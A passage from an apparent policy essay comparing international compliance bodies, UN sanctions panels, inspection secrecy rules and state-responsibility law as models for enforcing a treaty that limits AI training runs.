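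The branch first tried for consensus. If that failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the members present and voting, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries. If all ten members voted and four came from industrialised countries, eight yes votes would meet the three-quarters rule, but the decision would still fail if both no votes came from those four. Eight yes votes would always include at least four of the six developing-country members, so in practice the extra rule protected the smaller group, which was the accused state's own.

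Greece was the branch's first full case. A team of experts reviewing Greece's data reported that its system for estimating greenhouse gas emissions no longer met the rules after a change in the institutions responsible. The question reached the committee at the end of December 2007. The branch heard Greece, issued a preliminary finding in March 2008, and confirmed it in April. It suspended Greece's right to take part in the protocol's emissions trading until Greece fixed the system, and required a plan for doing so. The branch restored Greece's right that November.

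This was quick, and the penalty fitted the breach, since nobody should trade allowances on the basis of unreliable figures. The demand was also modest compared with the one Canada faced. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol, and its government estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, before the branch could judge its emissions.

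Lawyers also disagree on whether the branch's rulings were binding. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* calls the branch only a "possible exception" to the rule that such procedures do not produce formally binding decisions. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted the system by an ordinary decision. A losing state could appeal to the full meeting of the parties only if the ruling concerned its emissions target and the state claimed it had not received a fair hearing. The meeting needed a three-quarters vote to overturn the ruling.

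The Montreal Protocol's committee, by contrast, consists of governments and can only make recommendations. In an AI agreement, states with large AI companies might accept Kyoto's model more readily, because the double majority gives their nationals a real say without giving any government a veto.

### Rulings that stand unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also has individuals judge states, usually in panels of three. Under the older trade agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995, a panel's report took effect only if every member agreed, so the loser could block it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, and members now adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This is the most extreme form of reverse vote, and members have never rejected a report this way.

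Governments accepted automatic rulings partly because they could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom heard each case. The United States came to believe that this body was inventing obligations and missing its deadlines, so it blocked new appointments, which required consensus. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now keep the report from gaining legal force by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Losing governments have thus regained the veto that the 1995 reform took away. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its export ban on nickel ore in a case brought by the European Union. In 2020 the EU, China and other members agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves,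 but the United States did not join.

ICAO's rule also suspends a decision during an appeal, but its appeals go to a working court. A new treaty could let a ruling take effect if the appeal is not decided within a set time. It should also keep judges in office until their successors take over, so that one government cannot close the court by blocking appointments.

### Courts and councils compared

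| Case | Who decided | Proceedings began | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay's pulp mill | ICJ | May 2006 | April 2010 | Nearly 4 years |
| Japan's whaling | ICJ | May 2010 | March 2014 | 3 years 10 months |
| Flight MH17 | ICAO Council | March 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years 2 months, with an appeal pending |
| Greece's emissions data | Kyoto enforcement branch | December 2007 | April 2008 | Under 4 months |
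| Sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah | OPCW Executive Council | April 2020 | July 2020 | 3 months |
| Iran's safeguards failures | IAEA Board | May 2025 | June 2025 | 12 days |

The last three look faster in this comparison than they were, since each began with a report that others had spent months or years preparing. Even so, a court that starts from rival claims is far too slow for a dispute about a training run that may last a few months. Courts can issue interim orders sooner. The ICJ refused Argentina's request for one about ten weeks after the case began. An order to preserve computer logs might be the most useful thing a court could do in an AI dispute.

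The UN funds the ICJ, so states pay no court fees, whereas the parties to an arbitration usually pay the arbitrators. Lawyers, studies and expert witnesses are the larger expense, which would be hardest to meet for a poor state suing a rich one. A council, by contrast, already has a budget and a secretariat to do the technical work.

Secret evidence is easier to use in a council than in a court. A government can brief other council members privately on its intelligence, though the accused may then never see it. In court, each side sees what the other files, so a government has to disclose a secret or do without it. Judges also have limited means of getting documents from a state that refuses. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court asked Britain for its naval orders, Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. But because Albania controlled the territory,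 the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The WTO's Appellate Body went further in a 1999 dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies. It held that members must answer a panel's requests for information and that a panel may draw inferences if they do not. An AI treaty would need at least that rule, because the accused state would hold nearly all the records.

Losing states have accepted court rulings unevenly. Argentina now monitors the river jointly with Uruguay. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, but in 2015 it excluded disputes over marine life from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction and resumed hunting under a new programme. It left the whaling commission in 2019. Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* damages until the 1990s. Russia has appealed over MH17 but says the appeal "in no way amounts to" recognising the Council's actions, according to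 Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*.

When a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Nicaragua tried this in 1986, after the Court ruled that the United States broke international law by arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States vetoed the resolution.

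## Turning to the Security Council and its panels of experts

The UN Security Council, where the United States blocked Nicaragua's request in 1986, also receives the most serious cases under the weapons treaties. When the IAEA's Board or the OPCW's Council finds a breach, other governments have a reason to act but no obligation to. The Security Council can order economic sanctions and authorise force, and the UN Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

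The Security Council's orders also bind states that have left a treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the NPT, but it remained a UN member, and in 2006 the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons.

The Council can also turn a treaty body's request into an obligation. Early in 2006, the IAEA's Board could only ask Iran to stop enriching uranium. The Arms Control Association recounts that the Board then reported Iran to the Council, which required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with inspectors. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions.

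A substantive decision needs nine yes votes from the Council's 15 members and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. A permanent member accused of a breach can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

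### How a panel of experts works

Sanctions increase the number of states that can be in breach. After the Council banned arms sales to North Korea, any state that bought or sold them was in breach too. The Council sets up a committee of all 15 members for each sanctions regime, and adds a panel of experts for many of them. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports that Britain's UN ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that panels give independent advice, monitor how states apply and evade sanctions, and assist the committees.

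The Council created the North Korean panel in 2009, in resolution 1874, after the country's second nuclear test. The UN Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The members included Russian and Chinese experts. The panel gathered information from governments, companies, shipping records and news reports, and published detailed reports twice a year. Its mandate lasted one year, so the Council had to pass a resolution each March to renew it.

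A panel's findings have less legal weight than a decision by the IAEA's Board. For example, the experts may conclude that a ship carried banned coal and recommend that the committee blacklist its owner. The committee decides by consensus, so any Council member can block the listing. The panel cannot declare a state in breach or force its way into a port, but its experts can name any government, including one with a permanent seat, without a vote.

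### The end of the North Korean panel

The panel's last report, published in March 2024, ran to about 600 pages and described the panel's investigation of 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, a blog post highly critical of both governments, says the report also confirmed several Russian violations and noted that Russia had stopped releasing official trade data in April 2022. The panel had said it was looking into reported arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang.

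Russia and China had once backed this work, voting to create the panel in 2009 and, in 2017, for the toughest sanctions on North Korea, including a ban on employing its workers abroad. Their support weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that May they vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. Both still voted to renew the panel in March 2023, but Russia voted against renewing it a year later.

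The United States drafted the 2024 renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate. The Council postponed a vote planned for 22 March to allow more talks, which apparently produced no new text (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal*, 2024). The draft already contained concessions. It linked the renewal to wider discussions about the sanctions and about dialogue with North Korea (Malta's UN mission, *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal*, 2024), and it would have required the panel to keep its midterm report confidential (JURIST, *Russia vetoes renewal of UN expert panel monitoring North Korea*, 2024). Russia wanted the Council to go further and reconsider the sanctions themselves every year.

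On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a draft that would have extended the panel's mandate to 30 April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel*. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. The mandate ran out on 30 April 2024.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Western states were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that the sanctions had proved "irrelevant" to curbing its nuclear programme (Associated Press, 2024). He also complained that the panel "focuses on trivial matters" (Bottollier-Depois, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*, 2024). The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself (Japan's UN mission, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024).

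Nebenzia was right that the sanctions had not stopped North Korea from building weapons, but that is a reason to change them. Russia's veto left them fully in force and removed the people who checked whether anyone obeyed them. Russia was buying North Korean shells, so it had an obvious interest in that outcome. The veto doesn't prove that this was Russia's motive, but the timing makes Nebenzia's explanation hard to accept on its own.

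### Eleven states take over the monitoring

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work outside the UN. The members are the United States and ten of its allies or close partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, that October, covered North Korean cyber operations. The third, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September and covered the workers North Korea sends abroad to earn money for the state.

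In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the eleven governments summarised the team's estimates. At least 17 countries are suspected of hosting between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean workers, who earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Nearly all of the workers are in China and Russia, and some are building military drones in Russian factories.

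The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest, which suggests that the team has limited access to the places where they live. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) nevertheless gave the figure as "around 100,000". Even the lowest estimate would mean a large breach, because the Council had ordered every state to send these workers home by the end of 2019.

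The team relies on its members' own information and on public sources, and says it cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses. Before publishing, it followed the good practice of telling 35 countries what it planned to say about them, and it printed the replies that contained substantial new information.

The team has no UN mandate, so it cannot claim to speak for the Council, and the Council has passed no resolution asking states to answer its questions. It also has no members from China or Russia, the two countries that host almost all the workers. On the old panel, a Russian or Chinese expert could dispute a claim before publication, which made it harder for Moscow and Beijing to dismiss the claims that were published. North Korea's UN mission calls the team illegitimate because its members founded it outside the UN system, according to the Croatian outlet tportal's *UN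 oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*.

The eleven governments seem to consider the team second best, because they want the Council to restore the old panel with the same strength and structure. But no veto can close the team, and its work has some effect through national policy. Late in October 2026 the eleven and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber operations and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

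### Sanctions on Iran return without anyone to monitor them

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions, and its negotiators wanted to be able to restore them without giving Russia or China a veto. They wrote a form of reverse vote, which diplomats call "snapback", into Security Council resolution 2231. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return automatically 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

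France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a proposal to keep the sanctions lifted. It got only four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. A second attempt a week later also failed. The UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour. The sanctions came back on 27 September 2025.

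Snapback was fast because no neutral body had to find that Iran had broken the deal, but this also left nobody to settle whether the three governments still had the right to use it. Russia argues that they had forfeited that right through their own violations of the deal, which the United States had abandoned in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Russia and China say that snapback never took effect and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending any remaining restrictions. Britain says that the sanctions bind every UN member.

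The snapback also formally revived the Iran sanctions committee, created in 2006, and its panel of experts, created in 2010. Neither could start work without decisions that Russia and China could block. Council members could not agree on a chair for the committee. The UN Secretariat proposed eight experts in April 2026, and China and Russia rejected all of them, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

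Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that by 10 September 2026 the committee had not met in the year since its return. An American diplomat told the Council that day that the committee was functioning and had considered requests for exemptions, according to elbalad.news. Both accounts could be true if members handled the requests in writing, but the committee was clearly not monitoring much.

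A week later the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. The mandate expired at the end of September before anyone had joined the panel. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said reviving the sanctions would damage the Council's unity and obstruct diplomacy, as Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* reports. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners.

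Under a rule adopted in 2022, the General Assembly meets to debate every veto. It discussed this one on 1 October but cannot overturn it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that vetoes have also stopped resolutions to end the war that began in February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests that Western governments could set up a team like the one that monitors North Korea. Such a team would have the same weaknesses, and two permanent members say the sanctions it would monitor do not exist.

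### What the Council did with the IAEA's referral

The IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, eight days before the veto. When the Council met on 27 October to discuss the case, Russia and China voted against the agenda. They could not veto it because the vote was procedural, and the meeting went ahead with 11 votes in favour, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

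Grossi told the Council that Iran was still keeping inspectors away from its declared material everywhere except the Bushehr power plant, and urged Iran to cooperate without further delay.

The Council is not known to have adopted any measure in response by early December, and Russia or China could veto one. Iran said in a letter of 2 December that the IAEA's reports under resolution 2231 and the Council's meetings on that resolution had no legal basis, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

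The 2006 referral led to binding demands because all five permanent members were willing to allow them. The IAEA's procedure was much the same in both years, so treaty drafters cannot count on referral to produce a response when a permanent member sides with the accused.

### Mandates that lapse and mandates that last

Russia ended the North Korean panel by vetoing its renewal, but it could not end the sanctions that way because they have no expiry date. Repealing them would take nine yes votes and no veto, so Britain, France or the United States could keep them in place alone. In Mali, both the sanctions and the panel needed renewal, and both ended when Russia vetoed the extension in August 2023.

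| Case | Sanctions | Panel of experts | After the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2023 | Lapsed unless renewed | Lapsed unless renewed | Both ended |
| North Korea, March 2024 | No end date | Lapsed unless renewed | Sanctions stayed, panel ended |
| Iran, September 2026 | No end date, though Russia and China say they have lapsed | Lapsed unless renewed | Sanctions stayed on paper, panel ended |

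Any permanent member can end a mandate that needs Council renewal by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did in 2017 with the joint UN-OPCW mechanism in Syria. If a mandate instead continues until the Council ends it, any permanent member can keep it going by vetoing its closure. The OPCW's own identification team has no expiry date, and Russia has been unable to close it despite voting against it and withholding money.

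Permanent mandates have a drawback too. The sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, and the United States and Britain could keep them in place for years after other members wanted to relax them. Partly for this reason, Council members insisted more on time limits. States that fear being trapped this way have a fair case for regular review.

Drafters could meet that concern by letting a panel's mandate continue by default, with a review every few years at which a majority could end it and no one had a veto. The North Korean and Iranian panels, which received 13 and 11 of 15 votes, would have survived such a review.

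The renewal rule alone would not have saved the Iranian panel, which had a valid mandate for a year and still could not start work. A treaty also needs a rule for appointments. The head of the secretariat could propose experts, who would take up their posts unless a majority objected within a month. The committee's chair could rotate automatically, so that no member could leave the post empty.

The Council would be a poor place to send the most important cases under an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each veto any measure against themselves or a partner. Referral might still work against a smaller state that hosted a forbidden training run, if neither objected. Drafters would do better to write the inspectors' mandate into the treaty, with no expiry date, and to agree in advance on penalties that the parties can impose without the Council, such as cutting off exports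 of advanced chips to the violator.

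## Deciding what to keep secret and what to publish

The UN's panel on North Korea could publish its findings because its experts gathered most of their evidence outside the country. Inspectors who go inside reactors and chemical plants can publish less, because a government that expects them to reveal a plant's designs will keep them out or show them as little as it can. But if inspectors report a breach and withhold the evidence, other governments and the public have to take their word for it.

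### Who may see what

Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, in the text hosted by FAS, makes secrecy the default. The agency "shall not publish or communicate to any State, organization or person any information" it obtains under the agreement. It may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its work requires. It can publish summary information about the nuclear material it safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

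The chemical treaty has a similar rule. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks its release could do damage. The Secretariat must still give every party the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including their declarations. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three levels:

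| Level | Harm that disclosure could do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine correspondence, general reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished production details |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, customer lists |

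A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must handle it, and only those who need to know its contents may see it. If a state reveals something sensitive without choosing a level, inspectors treat it as Highly Protected. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and nobody can declassify a state's information without that state's written consent.

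States may not use secrecy "to conceal non-compliance", but it is less clear who can overrule a state that does. The Council or the Conference decides whether confidential information may leave the organisation, but the Director-General is supposed to get the written consent of the state concerned first. Under the policy, a state may not refuse consent to avoid its obligations, but a state in breach would presumably deny that this was its reason for refusing.

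Parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty share monitoring data with one another. They must protect whatever they receive in confidence and use it only for purposes connected with the treaty. The public gets much less of this data. In February 2026, the treaty's organisation told the public about two faint seismic events in China only after an American official had announced the time of the alleged test.

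The ozone regime is the most open of the four. Its committee publishes reports that name the countries concerned and give their figures to a hundredth of a tonne, leaving out only what a party supplied in confidence. This openness does governments little harm, because a national total for refrigerants usually reveals nothing about how a factory works. UN panels have also published reports naming governments, though diplomats bargained over publication, among other things, when they tried to save the panel on North Korea in 2024.

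### Restricted reports in the newspapers

In both Novembers since the 2025 strikes on Iran, reporters have obtained the IAEA's restricted report on the country almost as soon as member states did. The Associated Press quoted the first report on 12 November 2025, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Reuters saw the second on 13 November 2026, the day the IAEA issued it, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Iranian news site Tabnak then published what it said was the full text.

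Not every report stays restricted. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the agency's September report was public, but the text of the November report was not yet available when the article appeared.

These leaks probably do little damage to industrial secrets, because the agency writes the reports for diplomats from many countries. The larger problem is that whoever leaks a report chooses which journalist sees it first and which passages get attention. In its November 2026 report, the agency carefully limited its conclusion, writing that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material" (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026). A hurried reader could easily mistake this for an accusation of diversion, and both Libnanews and Tabnak explained that it was not.

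Restricting a report protects nobody if it leaks within hours. An agency would do better to publish such reports on a fixed date, perhaps the day the Board discusses them, after removing details that the state can show are sensitive. Everyone could then read the same text, including the accused state's reply.

### Letting inspectors look without taking

Treaties have several ways to let inspectors check a site without carrying its secrets away. The simplest is to leave the documents at the site. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises, as long as they can return to it later. The OPCW can also keep photographs and plans locked up at the inspected plant.

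Under managed access, the host shows inspectors what they need to judge compliance and shields the rest. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical. The host still has to demonstrate compliance, so if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to give inspectors another way to check.

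The OPCW also controls what leaves the site. The inspectors give the host copies of the material they gathered, and treat material as irrelevant unless they have listed and copied it. They may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or even leave equipment behind. But the host cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still think it is relevant after consulting the host. Drafters should adopt this rule, because otherwise a host could hide a breach by calling the evidence a secret.

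Clearing experts in advance is another safeguard. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities there. An AI inspectorate would need a list of experts already cleared, since a training run could finish during the notice period.

After an inspection, the Secretariat can put its findings into "less sensitive forms" before sending them beyond the inspected state, which in effect produces a full version and a reduced one. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a useful rule for deciding what to remove. A company that wants special protection for information bound for the IAEA must identify the relevant part of the document and give its reasons. The NRC weighs those reasons against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

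Publishing only a conclusion is riskier. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the OPCW published a short summary and gave the full report to its members. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then read aloud from a confidential laboratory report that mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical. He suggested that BZ was the real poison. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) recounts that the OPCW took a few days to explain that the BZ came from a control sample, included to test the laboratories. People who had only the summary could not have known this. Publishing a description of the testing method would have made the claim easier to rebut without revealing anything sensitive.

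### The Douma leak

The OPCW's secrecy rules also shaped the dispute over Douma, in which two inspectors rejected the official account. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and searched email records to find out how Ian Henderson's dissenting assessment had reached a website.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson had consulted university professors after the team leader told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained documents and images classified as Highly Protected. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had continued to discuss classified details with staff after leaving in 2018. The investigators could not establish who gave the assessment to the website.

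The OPCW called the breaches serious because others had used Henderson's paper to question its "competence and credibility". Its report does not identify any company that lost a trade secret or any witness whose identity became public. The OPCW's policy allows it to classify information to protect the treaty's credibility, but this ground is too broad, because an honest objection to weak reasoning can damage credibility as much as a malicious leak. Drafters could limit secrecy to information whose release would harm a state, a company, a witness or an unfinished investigation.

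In response, the OPCW introduced more training, required staff to confirm their secrecy obligations every year, and began reviewing its rules. It also punished Whelan, who says it barred him for life from working there. He appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003. According to Al-Bab, the judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought.

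Whelan (2026) says that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction, and that the OPCW's own submissions confirmed that it had withheld evidence on Douma. Al-Bab, which is very critical of Whelan, replies that the case was about discipline and did not test his claims about the attack. Al-Bab's reading of the ruling is better, but the case did reveal an email in which a senior official told staff that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". An organisation that answers a scientific objection this way gives people a reason to suspect its science, even if the science is right.

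Al-Bab also concedes that the OPCW's secrecy made it vulnerable, because activists could fill the gaps with their own story. Assad's government took advantage of this secrecy too. In April 2020 the Syrian Mission to the OPCW (2020) sent the Secretariat questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them on the OPCW's website, so a government that was hiding chemical weapons could present itself as the side asking for openness.

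States have another remedy if their own secrets leak. The treaty provides for a commission to settle confidentiality disputes that involve both a state and the OPCW, and the Conference appointed its first 20 members in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can hear the case. These measures would do little for an AI company that had lost a model worth billions of dollars, so an AI agreement would probably need a compensation fund.

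### What an AI inspectorate would have to protect

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that verification "risks leaking sensitive information". The risk differs a great deal between kinds of evidence. The greatest concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them has the finished product. Inspectors could work with each kind as follows:

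| Evidence | What a leak could cost | How inspectors could examine it | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself | Tests on the owner's site that return only a yes or no | How much computing went into training |
| Training code | Methods that competitors lack | Cleared experts read it on site and take no copies | Whether the machines trained one model or several |
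| Customer workloads | Private data of people outside the case | Totals, without the content | The share of computing that served customers |
| Chip locations | A list of targets for theft or attack | Full records, held by the secretariat | Totals for each country |

A finding could be specific without revealing any protected details. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they do 5 × 10¹⁸ a second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a week, three times the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run. The secretariat could publish the dates, the number of chips, the total and its margin of error. Other governments could check the arithmetic and compare it with their own estimates of the site's electricity use.

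They could not easily check whether the chips were training one model or serving customers. Scher and colleagues start their chip monitoring with this distinction, and an accused state would most likely dispute the finding on this point.

To let inspectors test its account of training, a developer could submit digital fingerprints of the model as training proceeds. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, but changing the file changes the code. Inspectors could later pick a stretch of training at random and have a computer inside the data centre repeat it from the saved files. If the new fingerprint matched the old one, they would know that the developer had described that stretch truthfully. They would take away only the result of this comparison.

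This is difficult because chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, and even a tiny difference changes the fingerprint. The developer would therefore have to train under controlled settings. Both sides would also need to trust the computer that does the checking. They could examine it together and then leave it on site permanently, as the OPCW does with equipment it cannot decontaminate. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. For now, producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which rules it out for large training runs.

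Neither method can reveal a training run that the developer never declared, so Scher and colleagues also want the parties to locate existing chips and track new ones. Inspectors would still need ordinary evidence, such as interviews, and rules for handling it. *Research Restriction Verification*, a draft treaty article published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would send reports on such evidence to an executive council, "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible". It does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and the accused state would want to make that decision itself.

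A refusal to cooperate is the easiest thing to publish. If a state will not let inspectors repeat part of a training run, the secretariat can announce the date, the request and the refusal without revealing anything about the model. Much of the IAEA's reporting on Iran since 2025 has been about refusals to cooperate.

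## Holding a state responsible for what its companies do

When a government turns inspectors away, the refusal is clearly the state's own act. If inspectors find that a model was trained above an agreed limit, a company probably trained it, and companies are not parties to treaties. A council or court therefore has to connect the company's act to a state before it can declare a breach.

Once the OPCW's team in Syria had identified the Syrian Air Force as the attacker, it was clear which state was responsible, because an air force is part of the state. In an AI case, a company might admit everything it did on the first day, and it could still be unclear whether the state was legally responsible.

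### When a company's act counts as the state's

The default rules are in the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Four of them matter most for companies:

- **Article 4:** a state answers for its own organs, from ministries and courts to local councils.
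- **Article 5:** it answers for any other body, including a private company, that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when the body is using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, its use of them counts as the state's act, but its ticket sales do not.
- **Article 8:** it answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11:** it answers for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

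A state is not responsible for anything else a company does. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of Iran's state-owned oil company, which had seized property. The seizure did not count as Iran's act because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. A privately owned AI developer has weaker ties to its government than that company had to Iran.

Government grants and contracts would not by themselves make a state responsible for what a company does. Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, but the International Court of Justice rejected its argument that the United States was responsible for everything the American-backed rebels did, even though the rebels had received "heavy subsidies". Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the rebels broke the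 law.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court held that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it, which is the situation Article 11 describes.

These rules apply only in the absence of what the Commission calls a "specific undertaking or guarantee". Treaty drafters can therefore write a stricter rule, and have done so in three main ways.

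### Making the state answer for the company

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private entity carries them out. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well.

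To find a breach under such a rule, a body would have to prove that the company's activity broke the treaty and that it was a national activity of the accused state. On the usual reading, it would not have to show that the government knew about the activity or was careless. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the American regulator had refused permission because it feared they would be too small to track. The regulator later made the company pay $900,000. If the satellites had broken the treaty, the United States could not have defended itself by arguing that it had refused permission.

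Some lawyers read Article VI more narrowly, as a duty to supervise. The question remains unsettled because the treaty has no body to rule on it. The treaty also leaves "national" undefined. An AI developer could be incorporated in one country and train its models in another, so drafters would have to specify which country is responsible for it, or make both responsible.

The Montreal Protocol gets much the same result because its limits are national totals, which automatically include what private factories make. A cap on a country's total computing power for training would work the same way, but a cap on each training run would need an express rule like Article VI.

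### Requiring a law and its enforcement

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and to back the ban with criminal penalties that also cover its citizens abroad. A party may not permit forbidden activities anywhere under its control. It must also tell the OPCW what laws it has passed and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties.

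A treaty body can check much of this without inspections, by comparing the state's criminal code with the treaty. If the code lacks the required offence, the state is in breach, even if nobody has made a chemical weapon. Proving poor enforcement is harder, because the body needs to know which cases the police ignored and why.

A state with a good law and an honest police force would not break Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention just because a criminal evaded both. In 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. If the treaty had applied, a complaint under Article VII would have been about Japan's laws and police, and the sect's guilt alone would not have proved a breach.

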